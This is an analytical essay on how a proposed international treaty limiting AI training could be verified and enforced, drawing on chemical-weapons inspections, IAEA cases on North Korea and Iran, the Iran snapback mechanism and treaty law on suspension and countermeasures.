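Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes on the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. Members may block a request only if they consider it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and preparations continue while they deliberate. A member that abstains or is undecided therefore helps the inspection go ahead.

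Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could at first block any inspection, because they would be the Council's only members and both would have to agree. Article X does not require a member to step aside when the suspected site is its own, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Council would need more members before the draft could copy the rule that bars the accuser and the accused from voting, because if the United States accused China, nobody would be left to vote.

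This arrangement is meant to make the Council reflect who holds power over AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to sign a treaty that lets others send inspectors into its military bases against its will. Each government would also run its own verification effort, with access to everything the coalition's technical body knows. That may partly reassure each about the other, but it relies on intelligence gathering in the cases where a visit would be most valuable.

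For all other Parties, the draft is faster and in some ways stricter than the chemical treaty. Its weak point is the approval of inspectors, since a suspected Party could object to one inspector after another. The coalition's technical body is supposed to prevent this by keeping lists of approved inspectors, but the lists work only if governments agree to the names before a dispute begins.

The annual limit of 20 visits protects states from harassment but makes a vague suspicion almost useless. If 200 buildings could plausibly hold the cluster, visiting 20 at random would give a one in ten chance of finding it. The chemical treaty has no annual limit. To discourage frivolous requests, its Executive Council reviews each inspection afterwards and considers whether the accuser should pay some of the cost if it abused its right to request one.

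### Getting through the gate

Under the chemical treaty, the accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 24 hours of the landing, it must accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a wider one. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing, and if the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours. Inspectors can therefore be delayed for up to 108 hours after landing, or five days including the minimum notice.

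In the meantime, the state can clean up. It doesn't have to start logging the vehicles that leave until 12 hours after the team lands, which may be a full day after it learned of the request. This delay may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because residues can remain in soil, waste water and equipment, and the treaty lets inspectors take samples around the edge of the site.

At a data centre, a trained model is easier to remove unnoticed than the chips. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a cluster of 10,000 chips contains over 160 tonnes of servers, and anyone watching the gate would probably notice the lorries needed to move them. A model can fit on a pocket-sized drive. The chemical treaty exempts people leaving the site from searches, but the MIRI draft allows officials to inspect them during the 24 hours before access. Such inspections would not stop an operator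 from sending the model out over a network or erasing the records of how it was trained.

The 24-hour limit starts only when the Council calls for the inspection, and Article X sets no deadline for the Council's decision. A run that began when the Council made the call would have completed about 4 × 10^23 operations by the time the inspectors entered, less than half the prohibited amount. If the Council debated for a week first, a run that began at the start of the debate could finish long before the inspectors entered.

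### What inspectors could establish at a chip cluster

An inspector cannot measure whether a state is trying to build superintelligence. As Trapp explains, an inspectorate has to translate the legal and political question into technical ones. The answers must bear directly on the legal question, come from methods that others can reproduce, and be possible to judge by criteria that everyone accepts. He considers this relatively simple for items such as missiles, which are few, easy to detect and made from components that governments can control. It is much harder in chemistry, where inspectors depend more on spot checks and estimates of risk.

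AI chips are closer to missiles in this respect. Current AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so an expert can tell them apart from other chips. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips applies regardless of what the chips are used for. In the hypothetical case, inspectors could prove a breach by opening a few racks, and it would hardly matter if their count was off by a thousand.

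Inspectors would find it much harder to prove that the chips had carried out a forbidden training run. The army might have been using them to run an existing model for translation, which would still breach the chip limit but would be far less alarming. Power consumption offers some clues, but Scher and Thiergart think workloads would be difficult to identify this way if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the inspectors. Inspectors would do better with temporary access to the code, which would let them see what a known workload looks like on that hardware.

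Another method is to account for the chips' time. The operator keeps a register of everything the chips have done, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check it. If the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run, the inspectors clear the operator. The method is demanding because a forbidden run may take only a small share of the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available, and at half their peak speed they need only about 560,000 to reach 10^24 operations. The register would therefore have to account convincingly for more than 92 per cent of the time. To rule out a run of 10^22 operations, above which the draft requires approval, it would have to cover more than 99.9 per cent.

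Repeating the jobs also requires a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". More fundamentally, the method needs honest records made during the run. The operator of a hidden cluster has no reason to keep any, and inspectors who arrive afterwards cannot reconstruct them.

The most promising techniques are therefore designed for declared sites, where monitoring is continuous. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. They believe this would require only minor changes to existing technology, but most of the other mechanisms they describe need years of research. A year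 later, in the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues still called verification research "nascent".

Inspectors could miss prohibited research altogether. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a small group looking for an entirely different route to machine intelligence might need only ordinary computers. They also consider it much easier to check whether someone is training a new system than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were too weak for this to matter much, but expected monitoring to become harder as systems improved.

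### Secrets and managed access

Governments have good reason to worry about inspectors. A data centre may contain valuable models, customers' private data and military plans, and a foreign expert allowed to look for one thing will see others. MIRI's own proposal lists leaks of sensitive information among its risks.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access, in which the inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over what they may see. The state may remove documents, cover equipment, log off computers, or admit only individual inspectors to certain rooms. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The convention allows measures to protect national security but forbids a state to use them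 to hide a violation.

Inspectors can do much of their work at a chemical plant with the computers switched off, but at a data centre the computers are the evidence. With the machines off, inspectors could still count the chips, provided they could look beneath any covers placed over the equipment, but they could not learn what the chips had been computing. A limit on hardware is therefore much more compatible with secrecy than a limit on training runs.

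Random selection can reduce the intrusion further. The chemical treaty lets a state ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings, or parts of a building, and examine only those. This sampling works well only against large clusters. Suppose a hall contains 200 racks, 20 of which hold forbidden chips. Inspectors who open 20 racks at random have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the operator has fitted all the forbidden chips into a single rack, the chance falls to 10 per cent.

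Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement, but the coalition's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, unfiltered. A third country that opened its data centre would have to trust the inspectors' discretion entirely, because both governments would see whatever the inspectors reported.

### Why states have not asked for a challenge inspection

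No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty since it took effect in 1997. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) was still urging governments to establish a precedent for such inspections.

The rules give an accuser several reasons to hesitate. A request must include all appropriate information behind the suspicion, which could expose an informant or reveal how much detail a satellite can capture. Requesting a challenge inspection also amounts to publicly accusing another government, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived.

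On 14 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria in response to a chlorine attack on the town of Douma. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, twice under a special decision of the Executive Council. The OPCW reported in March 2018 that they had found nothing inconsistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection if they had specific intelligence about the sites.

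His account of the earlier visits also suggests why they might have had little faith in another one. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW notified Syria that inspectors would come on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. Even then they did not inspect every area, although the Council had demanded unrestricted access. Greengarden suggests that Syria had time to move cylinders of chlorine, which also has ordinary industrial uses. A challenge inspection would have been faster under the rules, but Syria would still have controlled the road to the site.

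Long disuse makes inspections harder to request, because a government that asked for the treaty's first inspection would be making an extraordinary accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice visits common from the start, including visits to states that nobody suspects. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 visits a year is ample for this, but each visit would require "credible information" and the Council's consensus, so visits might become rare under that agreement too.

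### When a state refuses

The best-known refusal to allow an inspection was North Korea's. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to contain waste from this work. Analyzing the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really produced.

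In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, used the agency's power under its agreements with individual states to demand a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. The agency's Board of Governors examined the satellite images and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March, before the deadline, North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

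North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but postponed the full accounting, and inspectors never examined the waste. The agency had detected the discrepancy and identified the right places to look, but it failed because the other states could not make refusing inspectors worse for North Korea than admitting them.

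Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The Board therefore did not have to prove that North Korea had made a weapon. This rule shifts the burden of proof to the state, because a state that keeps inspectors out also prevents the verification that would clear it.

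An AI treaty could make refusing an inspection a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every party to permit a challenge inspection, so a state that turned away the team would violate that duty even if it had no chemical weapons. A state that allows only partial access must offer other ways to address the suspicion. The inspection team's final report must describe how much access and cooperation it received, so any obstruction becomes part of the evidence before the Executive Council.

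The MIRI draft combines the two approaches unevenly. Under Article X, access "must be granted" within 24 hours. Refusal is therefore a breach, and the Council could respond with measures such as a call for sanctions. But a breach of Article X is not on the list of violations that allow a single Party to take Protective Actions such as sabotage or force. To act alone, a Party would need credible evidence of a listed violation, such as a hidden cluster or forbidden training. Refusal might be part of that evidence without being enough by itself. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how AI chips are being used, the operator must switch them off.

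How strongly a refusal suggests guilt depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose the other Parties think there is a 20 per cent chance that the base contains a hidden cluster. They expect a guilty state to refuse nine times out of ten, and an innocent one to refuse three times out of ten to protect its secrets. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt to 43 per cent. If managed access protects secrets well enough that only one in twenty innocent states refuses, a refusal raises it to 82 per cent. Better protection for secrets therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of guilt, as well as making inspections easier to accept.

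If the penalty for refusing an inspection is much smaller than the penalty for a proven cluster, a guilty state will refuse. Equal penalties would remove that advantage, but they would also punish an honest government protecting a real secret as if it had been caught cheating. A treaty could reduce this risk by starting with a smaller penalty for refusal and raising it quickly if the state also rejects managed access, other inspectors and any other reasonable way of clearing itself. However, each further offer takes time, and the chips inside the building may still be running.

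## Deciding that a member is in breach

An inspection report has no consequences until somebody decides that it proves a breach, and the rule for making that decision can matter as much as the evidence. On 10 September 2026 the UN Security Council voted on whether to discuss Iran's nuclear programme. Eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia against, and two abstained, so the discussion went ahead, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*. A week later the Council divided in the same way over whether to keep a panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran, but the proposal failed, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). The outcomes differed because permanent members can veto substantive decisions but not decisions about the agenda.

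The drafters of a treaty have to settle who decides whether a member is in breach, how many of them must agree, how strong the evidence must be and how long the process may take. Dunworth explains that drafters can answer these questions differently for each treaty. A court could decide, but Dunworth finds that governments have made relatively few attempts to take weapons disputes to the International Court of Justice. They have mostly preferred councils of governments, whose members may have allies to protect.

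### How many members must agree

Suppose three governments sit on a council that decides whether a state is in breach. Each has an 80 per cent chance of voting to find a breach if there was one, and a 10 per cent chance if there was not. If they judge independently, the voting rule greatly affects both the council's chance of finding a real breach and its chance of condemning an innocent state.

| Votes needed for a finding | Chance that a guilty state is in trouble | Chance that an innocent state is in trouble |
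| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 90% | 3% |
| Any one | 99% | 27% |

As in the deterrence condition, the gap between the two chances is what matters. In this example, it is widest under majority voting, at 87 percentage points, compared with 72 when a single accuser is enough and 51 when everyone must agree.

Real governments do not judge independently. China and Russia took the same side in both votes on Iran in September 2026, and two members that always vote together count as little more than one judge. A government may also protect an ally regardless of what the inspectors found. Under a unanimity rule, one such member can block every finding against that ally, whereas a majority could outvote it.

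### The IAEA Board and the Security Council

Under the IAEA's system, one body decides whether a state is in breach and another decides the penalty. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides, by a simple majority of those voting, whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The Board then reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members vetoes them.

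Iran has been through this process twice. The first time began in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Britain, France and Germany spent the next few years trying to negotiate a suspension of enrichment, and the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with inspectors, and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The first sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the plants were revealed. All five permanent members voted for them, so the system worked as its designers had intended, though slowly.

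The Board made its next finding on 12 June 2025. It cited Iran's repeated failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations, according to a Persian text of an IAEA report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

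The Board did not report the June finding to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, almost 15 months later. The report required a separate resolution, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains. The IAEA's Statute says that the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but the Board can evidently choose when. An opinion article, ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), counts three times that the Board postponed the report.

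Some of this delay may have been sensible. In September 2025 the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement with Iran in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and a referral that week might have ended it. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November anyway, the same day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium. After that, the benefit of waiting is less clear.

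The referral passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Under a rule requiring two thirds of all 35 members, it would have fallen one vote short of the 24 needed. Under a unanimity rule, Niger alone could have blocked it.

Unlike in 2006, Russia and China now oppose any penalty in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). A majority of the Board can therefore establish a breach over Russian and Chinese objections, but it cannot ensure that the finding has serious consequences for Iran.

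### Snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran foresaw this problem. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and the Security Council suspended its sanctions on Iran. If Iran cheated, restoring the sanctions would ordinarily have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore included a snapback rule, under which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off.

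The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes how snapback worked. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. That resolution needed nine votes, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it, so Iran's accusers could restore sanctions without winning a vote.

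Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted against continuing the sanctions relief. According to the three governments, the sanctions returned on 27 September.

Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran have returned. Russia argues that the three European governments and the United States lost the right to use the mechanism for restoring them because they had violated the deal, which the United States left in 2018. China maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Security Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*.

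Whether the sanctions expired depends on who had the right to give notice. If the notice was valid, the sanctions returned three weeks before the resolution was due to end, and its end date didn't affect them. If the notice was invalid, the sanctions were still suspended on 18 October and ended permanently that day. No judge accepted by both sides has ruled on the question. The negotiators made the penalty automatic but provided no way to settle whether someone had triggered it properly.

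A government accused of hiding chips under an AI agreement would make the same argument, because its accuser would probably have some lapse of its own, such as a late declaration or a disputed training run. The drafters could state that a Party's own breach does not cancel its right to give notice, or let a panel chosen in advance decide within a few days whether it does.

Snapback also left Russia and China able to obstruct enforcement of the sanctions. Council members have not agreed on a chair for the Iran sanctions committee, so it cannot meet. Diplomats told The National that China and Russia rejected all eight candidates for the committee's expert panel in April 2026. In September the two countries vetoed the panel's mandate. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member with or without a panel. Governments that accept the snapback can apply the sanctions, while those that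 reject it can keep trading with Iran with less risk of an independent body reporting the trade. A treaty that copied snapback would also need to appoint its monitors in advance and keep them in office until a vote removed them.

The rule may not transfer easily for two more reasons. First, the Council had already agreed on the sanctions in earlier resolutions, so snapback only had to revive them. Members of a new AI coalition would have to agree on penalties before anybody had broken the rules, while each wondered whether it might be the target. Second, one participant's notice was enough to start the process, so snapback resembles the last row of the table above. It makes action against a guilty state much more likely but gives an innocent one less protection.

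### The Executive Council in the MIRI draft

Article XI of the MIRI draft gives the Executive Council both the finding of a violation and the response to it. A Party that suspects another of a violation notifies that Party, the Council and the head of the coalition's technical body. The accused Party must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the accuser can turn to the Council, which may ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection. The Council then determines whether there was a violation.

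If there was a breach, the Council can require extra monitoring or restrictions on the state's AI work, or require it to give up AI hardware. The state has a duty to comply. The Council can also call for sanctions or recommend that Parties take Protective Actions, but the other Parties are free to ignore either. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council could also take its recommendations to the United Nations, where the five vetoes would apply again.

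The consensus rule for inspections also applies to these decisions, so at first the United States and China would both have to agree. They could invite other Parties to attend a debate, but those Parties would have no vote. The advantage is speed, since two governments that agree can act within hours without consulting 33 others. Together they would also have far more power to hurt a violator than the IAEA's Board has.

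The drawback is that either government could block a finding against itself, just as it could block an inspection, and an ally of either would be nearly as safe. A state in Iran's position at the UN would be even safer under this rule, because it would need only one ally, and that ally would not have to defend its vote before 13 other members. With the invented figures used earlier, two members who must agree would find a guilty state in breach 64 per cent of the time. The drafters expect that other powerful states may join, and a third member with a veto would lower the figure to 51 per cent.

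A coalition could let findings of breach stand unless they are rejected, as the World Trade Organization did for its rulings. The technical body would make the finding, and only the United States and China together could reject it, so neither could shield an ally alone. The draft instead lets each of them veto any decision of the technical body. They probably wouldn't sign without that veto, since international officials could then find either government in breach, and it could block the finding only if its rival agreed.

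### How strong the evidence must be

The draft does not specify a standard of proof for a finding under Article XI. It requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Actions. The wording is surprisingly similar given that Protective Actions can include airstrikes, but the draft also requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort.

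A coalition could set a different standard for each measure by comparing the harm from two mistakes. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent state and M the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is P, acting has an expected harm of (1 − P) × F and doing nothing has an expected harm of P × M. Acting is therefore better when P is greater than F / (F + M).

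Suppose missing a real project would do 100 units of harm. If halting an innocent data centre for a week would do 1 unit, the coalition should order a halt whenever the probability of guilt is above about 1 per cent. If wrongful sanctions would do 50 units, it should wait until the probability exceeds 33 per cent. If a mistaken airstrike would do 400, the threshold is 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that each measure would work, but the thresholds would probably stay in the same order. In the earlier example, a state's refusal of an inspection raised the probability of guilt to 43 per cent. With these numbers, that would justify a halt and sanctions, but not an airstrike.

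A government's intentions are much harder to prove than physical facts such as the amount of uranium in a store. Iran, for example, has always denied wanting a nuclear weapon. The MIRI draft avoids this difficulty through its definitions, under which anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. The coalition would need to show only that the training took place, and a government could not defend itself by claiming that the system was for weather forecasting.

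Proving a breach may be impossible if inspectors cannot get in, so nuclear safeguards allow a finding that compliance could not be verified. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is much weaker than accusing Iran of diversion. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and it no longer knows how much survives.

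A rule that counts missing assurance against a state is fair only if the state is responsible for the gap. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's ambassador told the Board that the American and Israeli attacks had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Western governments call this stonewalling, and the charge has some merit 17 months after the first strikes, but the attacks did destroy some of what the inspectors would have checked. The same dispute could arise over a data centre if another Party had sabotaged it and its operator could no longer produce the records. In such a case, a treaty might still require the state to admit inspectors but excuse the absence of records that an attack demonstrably destroyed.

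### A training run against the clock

If an H100 chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a little less than in the earlier estimates, then a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the length of the run in seconds.

The draft's procedure takes at least six days if the accuser asks for clarification first and the accused takes the full five days to answer. Even if the Council then calls for an inspection immediately, the inspectors get in 24 hours later. The table assumes that the run begins at the first complaint, which favors the coalition.

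| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Stage of the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Inspectors enter with about a fifth of the run complete |
| 5,000 | 6 days | The run ends about five hours before inspectors enter |
| 10,000 | 3 days | The run ends before the accused must clarify anything |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | The run ends before the accused must acknowledge the complaint |

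A violator with more than about 4,800 chips could therefore finish within the six days. If the Council spent another week debating, about 2,200 chips would be enough. If the accuser skipped the questions and the Council called for an inspection at once, leaving only the 24 hours for access, the violator would need about 29,000.

Improving an existing model takes even less time. The draft sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, for further training of existing models, including those built before the agreement. A cluster of 1,000 chips would pass that limit in just under three days. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days so that Parties would wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions, but they admit even five days may be too long.

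The older procedures were not designed for anything this fast. The run on 1,000 chips would finish about a day before snapback's 30 days ended. In the 15 months between the Board's finding on Iran and its report to the Security Council, the same chips could have completed the run 15 times.

This comparison may overstate how immediate the danger is, because the drafters deliberately set the legal limit low, at 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips and more than a year and a half on 5,000. If the real danger began only at 10^26 FLOP, the coalition could learn of a breach after the violator had passed the legal limit and still have time to stop the project.

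But better training methods would shrink this margin. At the threefold yearly improvement that the drafters cite, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what a run of 10^26 does now in a little over four years. If the draft's restrictions on research failed to prevent this, a procedure that was fast enough when the treaty took effect would become too slow.

### A halt pending inspection

Shorter deadlines would help, but a council that has to judge a complicated case in seven hours will make mistakes. An interim measure avoids some of this pressure by stopping the activity before the council judges the case. The International Court of Justice can similarly order provisional measures to protect the parties' rights until it decides a case.

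The MIRI draft already contains parts of such a power. The technical body can order a pause in a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. A Party that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and only the technical body can let it resume. The head of the technical body can also tighten the compute limits immediately for 30 days, without the Council's approval, when waiting would be a security risk.

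None of these provisions clearly covers a suspected hidden cluster whose existence the government denies. The pause depends on monitoring, which a hidden cluster avoids, and the duty to halt applies only to a run already discovered. Either the United States or China could also veto a pause. The drafters could close the gap by letting the head of the technical body order a suspected site to stop computing as soon as the Council receives a credible complaint. The order would last until inspectors have reported, unless the United States and China both agree to lift it sooner.

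A halt would cost an innocent operator a modest amount. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, or just under $3 million for the six days of the procedure. A training job can usually restart from its last saved copy, so the operator would lose time but not the work. The coalition could compensate operators whom the inspectors clear, and make the accuser pay if it had invented the evidence. Without such a rule, Parties would be tempted to use complaints to interrupt their competitors' lawful work. A halt would do much more harm at a site that ran a hospital system or an air-defence network, so the order would need to exempt such services or let them run under inspectors' supervision.

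A guilty operator could also restart from a saved copy, so it would lose only time. The order would therefore have to forbid it from moving chips, copying models or deleting records. Outsiders could not check all of this, but they could more easily see whether a large cluster was running than work out what it was computing, because the chips turn almost all the power they draw into heat.

Iran's first case also shows how a halt can fail. In 2006 the Security Council imposed what was in effect an interim measure, demanding that Iran stop sensitive nuclear work while the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated. Iran refused. The Council then only had to decide whether Iran had obeyed the order, which was simpler than judging its intentions, and it imposed sanctions within months. An AI coalition could likewise treat defiance of a halt as a breach in itself, without waiting to learn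 what the chips had been used for.

If the accused had 12 hours to halt, a run on 10,000 chips that started when the complaint was made would be about one sixth complete by the deadline. Finishing within those 12 hours would take roughly 58,000 chips. A cluster of that size would draw between 60 and 90 megawatts, which is much harder to hide on a military base.

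## Suspending treaty benefits and taking collective countermeasures

When a council finds a government in breach, or the government ignores an order to halt, the other Parties can respond in several ways without force. A state may recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid or stop selling chips that it never promised to sell. These acts, which lawyers call retorsion, are unfriendly but break no obligation, so they need no legal justification. A Party may also stop performing its obligations under the AI treaty. Or it may try to make the violator comply by breaking some other promise to it, such as one under an aviation agreement. This last response is called a countermeasure, and it is subject to the most conditions.

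### Suspending the treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules for making, applying and ending treaties. Its Article 60 applies after a material breach, which the article defines as an unauthorised repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose (FCDO, 1980). The definition requires the violated provision to be essential but sets no minimum size for the violation, so, read literally, it could cover a training run 1 per cent over a compute cap.

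After a material breach of a multilateral treaty, all the other Parties may agree unanimously to suspend or terminate it, either with the violator alone or among all Parties. A Party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any Party may suspend the treaty for itself if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance of its obligations. Dunworth considers that threshold high and adds that governments may be politically unwilling to abandon a weapons treaty that serves a common interest, even when the law allows it.

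These rules are poorly suited to a compute cap. Joint suspension needs the agreement of every Party except the violator, so one ally among a hundred Parties could block it. Suspension between two Parties works for things that one state can give or deny another, such as safety research or a promised supply of chips, but not for the cap, because a state cannot exceed the cap towards one Party while observing it towards the rest. Only the "radically changes" rule would let a single Party drop the cap altogether, and that Party could then build the dangerous models the treaty exists to prevent.

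Under Article 72, the Parties must refrain during a suspension from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. A Party that used the suspension to train a much more powerful model would arguably violate that duty, since nobody could later be sure that it had deleted every copy.

The procedure is also slow. A Party that wants to suspend must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips could complete about thirty training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. If any Party objects, as the violator presumably would, the Parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after 12 months, either side may start conciliation. The conciliation commission then has another 12 months to report, and its report is not binding.

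The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it treats much of it as customary law, and China joined with a reservation against the article on conciliation. Article 65(5) may matter more in practice than the formal notice procedure. It allows a Party that gave no notice to invoke the breach later, when someone accuses it of failing to perform. A government in a hurry could therefore stop performing first and give its legal justification afterwards.

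### Whether a compute cap stands or falls as a whole

When the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted the "radically changes" rule in the 1960s, it used disarmament as its example. If one state rearms, every other state has less reason to stay disarmed, and it would be unfair to hold them all to the treaty until they unanimously agreed on a response.

A cap on training looks similar. In Article XII of the draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Parties recognise that developing superintelligence anywhere on earth would threaten all of them. A tribunal would therefore have little difficulty treating one Party's project as a harm to all the Parties.

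But the test concerns each Party's position regarding *further performance*, which is narrower than whether the breach endangers that Party. If superintelligence gives its builder a decisive advantage, a rival's breach removes the other Parties' reason to respect the cap, as it would under a disarmament treaty. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a second project would protect nobody, so the other Parties have as much reason as before to respect the cap, even though the breach puts them in much greater danger. The people most worried about extinction therefore have a somewhat weaker argument for releasing every Party from the treaty, though they strongly oppose such a release anyway.

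The words "every party" cause another difficulty, because most members of a worldwide AI treaty could not carry out a forbidden run anyway, so a rival's breach would hardly change what they do. A compute cap still probably qualifies, because the rule depends on the character of the treaty, and each party gave up an option in return for the others' restraint. The Council of Europe's convention almost certainly does not qualify, because its duties protect individuals, and a government that spies on its citizens with AI gives its neighbours no reason to do the same. Article 60 also bars states from suspending provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect human beings.

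### Countermeasures by an injured Party

Who may take countermeasures depends on the same classification. In its articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission (2001) distinguished injured states from others with a legal interest in compliance. Under Article 42, a state is injured if the violator owed the duty to it individually. If the violator owed the duty to a group, a member is injured when the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every member other than the violator. If breaching a compute cap meets that last test, it injures every other Party. Under Article 48, members that are not injured may still demand that the violator stop and make reparation to its victims, provided the duty protects a collective interest of the group.

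The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts use them as the main statement of the law. An injured state may suspend obligations it owes the violator to make it comply, but not to punish it. The suspended obligation need not be the one the violator broke. This matters for AI because a state limited to responding in kind could answer a forbidden training run only by conducting one itself.

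A state that takes countermeasures after misjudging the facts acts unlawfully, even if it acted in good faith. In the earlier invented example, a refused inspection raised the probability of a hidden cluster to 43 per cent. A Party that froze assets on that evidence would more likely than not be punishing a state that had no cluster. If the treaty makes refusal a breach, the Party would be safer basing the measure on the refusal, but it could then do only as much as a refusal justifies.

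The response must be proportionate to the injury. In a 1978 arbitration, France had stopped an American airline from switching passengers to a different aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending all Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal found this not clearly disproportionate because it considered the principle at stake for American aviation policy as well as the airlines' losses. In a later case, Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by taking control of the shared river and diverting it. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that this response was disproportionate.

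An AI coalition would have to apply this test to a breach that may not have hurt anyone yet. The Air Services case helps the coalition because a tribunal may consider the importance of the rule as well as the damage done. It would still be hard to say what value of frozen assets would be proportionate to a given rise in the risk of catastrophe.

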